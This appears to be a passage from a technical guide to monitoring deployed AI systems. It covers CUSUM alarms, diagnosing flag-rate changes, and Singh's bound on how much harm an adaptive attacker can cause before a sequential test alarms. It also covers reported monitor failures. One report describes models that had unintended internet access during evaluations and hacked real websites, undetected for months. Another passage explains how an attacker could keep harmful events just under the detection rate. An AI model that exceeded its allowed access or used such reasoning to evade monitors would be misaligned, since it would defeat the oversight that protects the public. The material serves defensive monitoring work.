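A developer can quickly check an alarm by counting flags in fresh traffic. Suppose the flag rate is normally 0.1% and a CUSUM has signalled a rise to 0.2%. At a million exchanges a day, the next 20,000 take 29 minutes. They should contain about 20 flags if nothing has changed and 40 if the rate has doubled. A developer who treats 30 or more flags as confirmation would confirm 96% of real doublings and 2% of false alarms. The exchanges just before the alarm can't be used for this check, because their unusual flag count triggered it.

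An alarm may have been real even if the count is normal afterwards, since a short burst of misuse may have ended, so someone should still read the flags that led to the alarm. A high count could also come from a baseline that was too low from the start, so it doesn't prove that anything changed.

### Model, users or monitor

Three checks help locate the cause of an alarm. Scores on reference prompts show whether the model, the probe or the serving system has changed. Counts of topics, languages and prompt lengths show whether the mix of requests has changed. Human reviewers can then read a sample of flags from before and after the alarm and label each one true or false.

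Suppose 10% of flags were true before the alarm. At a flag rate of 0.1%, that is 100 true flags and 900 false ones per million exchanges. The rate then doubles to 2,000 flags per million. If reviewers find that 55% are now true, there are 1,100 true flags and still 900 false ones, so misuse has probably grown. If only 5% are true, there are still 100 true flags but 1,900 false ones, so the monitor is reacting to something harmless. Reading 20 flags from each period is usually enough to recognise a rise from 10% to 55%, but reliably detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes more than 400 from each.

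| Reference scores | Mix of requests | Flags per million exchanges | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change | Chance, or a change that has ended |
| Same | Changed | More false ones | Users with harmless requests that score high |
| Same | Same or changed | More true ones | Users attempting more misuse |
| Same | Same | More false ones | Ambiguous: new wording within a topic, or reference prompts that are too narrow |
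| Moved | Same | More false ones | The model, the monitor or the serving system |
| Moved | Same | More true ones | Ambiguous: higher scores catch more attacks, but misuse may also have grown |
| Moved | Changed | Any change | Ambiguous: probably more than one cause |

If the reference scores have changed, the developer can run the current probe on stored activations from the old model. If this reproduces the old scores, the probe hasn't changed, and the cause is in the model or the serving system. If it doesn't, the probe or its software has changed.

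A product launch can change the model and the users on the same day. To separate the two effects, the developer can run old and new requests through both versions of the model. Suppose the flag rate is 0.10% for old requests on the old model, 0.13% for old requests on the new model, 0.15% for new requests on the old model and 0.20% for new requests on the new model. The total rise is 0.10 percentage points. Changing only the model adds 0.03 points, and changing only the requests adds 0.05. The remaining 0.02 comes from the interaction between the two changes.

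None of the combinations in the table proves that the model has become less safe. Even a rise in true flags may mean only that more people are trying to misuse it. To find out whether the model now helps them more often, the developer has to audit its responses, as Richter and colleagues did. Reviewing flags also can't reveal attacks the monitor misses, so reviewers should read some unflagged exchanges too, especially those just below the threshold.

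WATCH automates part of this diagnosis but needs true labels, and most diagnosis in practice still depends on people. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. None of them covered the whole system, although a fault can start in the data, the model, the serving system or the application that uses the output. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

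### Restarting the statistic and rebuilding the baseline

After an alarm, the developer can restart the statistic at zero, which discards the accumulated evidence, or rebuild the baseline, which changes what counts as normal. The table gives a reasonable choice for each finding.

| Finding | Statistic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Restart | Keep |
| A cause that the developer has removed, such as a faulty update | Restart after the repair | Keep |
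| A lasting change that the developer accepts, with a monitor that still works | Restart | Rebuild from traffic after the change |
| A lasting change that has made the monitor unreliable | Restart after retraining the monitor | Rebuild with the new monitor |
| No explanation | Keep the old one running and start another from zero | Keep |

After an unexplained alarm, it helps to run both the old statistic and a new one. The old one shows whether the shift persists, since it will tend to fall if traffic returns to normal, while the new one can still detect a further change.

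Restarting a CUSUM after every dismissed alarm can hide a lasting shift. For example, a CUSUM might be designed to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, with an average of one false alarm a week on a service that handles a million exchanges a day. If the scores of 1% of the traffic rose by two standard deviations and stayed there, the CUSUM would raise an alarm about every day and a half, by a standard approximation. A check of a few hundred fresh exchanges would find nothing unusual, so the developer might dismiss each alarm as the expected weekly one. Over four weeks, however, there would be about 18 alarms instead of four. The probability of that many by chance is about one in four million. Developers should log dismissed alarms and monitor how often they occur.

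Rebuilding the baseline after each dismissed alarm is worse. If every alarm follows a 20% rise in the flag rate and the developer accepts the new rate as normal each time, ten dismissals raise the accepted rate from 0.1% to 0.62%.

### How much can happen before an alarm

Silence is strong evidence only against shifts that the rule would probably have detected by now. The flag CUSUM for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 36,000 exchanges to detect that rise, so a quiet day with a million exchanges makes a lasting doubling very unlikely. But at a flag rate of 0.12%, the same CUSUM would raise an alarm less than once in ten million exchanges on average, so a quiet day is little evidence against a rise of that size.

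Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how many extra harmful events can occur before a sequential betting test raises an alarm. A gambler who bets only on a rise to 0.2% tends to lose money when the true rate is 0.12%. An attacker could hold the rate there and cause 200 extra events per million exchanges, with at most about a 10% chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100. Singh's gambler avoids this weakness by dividing the initial wealth equally among H bets, each on a different event rate above the reference rate p₀, where H is the maximum number of exchanges or tasks. The system shuts down permanently when total wealth reaches 1/α.

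If K events have occurred after t exchanges, the excess over the reference rate is K − p₀t. For H of at least 8, it can never be larger than

√( H × (ln(H/α) + ε) / 2 ) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)

The proof starts from the fact that total wealth is below 1/α as long as there is no alarm. Each bet started with 1/H, so none can have multiplied its share by H/α or more. Usually, one of the bets is on a rate close to the observed one, p̂ = K/t. The logarithm of that bet's growth is almost t times the divergence between p̂ and p₀, which gives

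t × D(p̂‖p₀) < ln(H/α) + ε

where ε allows for the gap between p̂ and the nearest bet. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least 2(p̂ − p₀)², and solving for the excess gives the square root in the formula. Singh covers the remaining cases separately. The added 1 is for the event that sets off the alarm.

In one of Singh's examples, p₀ is 22.5%, H is 100 tasks and α is 5%. Then ln(100/0.05) is 7.60 and ε is 0.86, so the limit is √(100 × 8.46/2) + 1, or 21.6 extra events, on top of the 22.5 expected at the reference rate. Singh also computed the best possible strategy for an attacker who can see the gambler's wealth, which produces an average of 13.7 extra events.

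The formula is far too loose for rare events. With a reference rate of 0.05%, 100,000 exchanges and α = 1%, it allows about 5,080 extra events, when only 50 would normally occur. Most of this allowance comes from ε, which is about 500 here although the actual gap is negligible. Applying the divergence inequality directly, without ε or Pinsker's inequality, lowers the limit to about 46 extra events. Even with this limit, the monitor could stay silent while the number of harmful events nearly doubles.

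This is an upper limit on the excess harmful events that can occur without an alarm, and it holds only under strict conditions. The monitor has to record every harmful event. If it counts flags instead, there is no limit on attacks that set off no flag. The shutdown also has to be permanent, because each restart allows further excess. The excess is measured from p₀, so if p₀ is 0.05% but the true normal rate is 0.03%, an attacker can cause another 20 events per 100,000 exchanges. The limit is little help when a single event would be a disaster.

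### Eleven months without classifiers

A monitor may also be silent because it isn't running. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title phrase for a failure during which every deployed measurement looks normal. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, complaint or manual review. The sample is small, and it can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

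Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses such a failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and held around 133 million exchanges, and that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. The setting had also switched off the logging, so the traffic never reached any review system.

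Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful output. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but concludes that other, similar gaps are now more likely.

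The classifiers were not necessarily activation probes, but the same setting could silence a probe.

Anthropic also took months to notice break-ins by its own models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation and hacked real websites in three of them. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Sampling can easily miss events this rare, since reading a random 1% of transcripts would give only about a 3% chance of including any of the three. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes extending the company's monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced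 models as agents.

### An alarm for too few flags

A developer can detect a dead monitor by raising an alarm when flags are unusually rare. Anthropic's shadow deployment in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If the contractors' exchanges had the same expected rate and were independent, the probability of no flags in n exchanges would be

(1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

This probability falls to one in a million at about 27,600 exchanges. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so an alarm set at that length would have sounded after about 100 minutes. With a working classifier, it would raise a false alarm about once in 14 years.

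The true expected rate on that traffic may have been very different. Contractors do assigned work, and most of their conversations were short, so a classifier had fewer chances to flag something. Contractors who are paid to provoke harmful output raise the rate, but probably in bursts with long gaps. Sonnet 5's later check found only nine high-risk transcripts per million exchanges, or 0.0009%, although it used a different classifier and counted whole transcripts.

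| Assumed flag rate | Basis | Exchanges without a flag, probability one in a million | Time at 400,000 exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Shadow deployment on ordinary traffic | 27,600 | 100 minutes |
| 0.0009% | All 1,197 transcripts | 1.5 million | 4 days |
| 0.00005% | Only the 62 outside known testing | 30 million | 2.5 months |

Even at the lowest rate, the alarm would have sounded well before eleven months. If flags came in bursts, the developer would need to wait longer, and could estimate how long from a period when the classifier was known to work.

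The alarm also has to count exchanges that the monitor never logged. In Anthropic's case, the same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the unmonitored exchanges would have been missing from both the flag count and the exchange count, and the flag rate on the remaining traffic would have looked normal. The developer should therefore take the exchange count from a separate system, such as billing, and compare it with the flag count.

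Each route into the model needs its own flag count. If a route carries 1% of all traffic and loses its monitor, the overall flag rate falls only from 0.05% to 0.0495%, which nobody would notice.

An unusually low flag rate may mean that the monitor has failed, but attackers may also have left, or a model update may have lowered all the scores. Sending harmful test prompts through each route every day tests the monitor more directly. If a working monitor has an 80% chance of detecting each prompt, independently of the others, it misses nine in a row only about once in two million tries. This test doesn't depend on what users normally ask, but the prompts have to carry the same settings as real traffic. Test prompts from an ordinary account would have passed through working classifiers, so they wouldn't have revealed the fault on the contractors' platforms.
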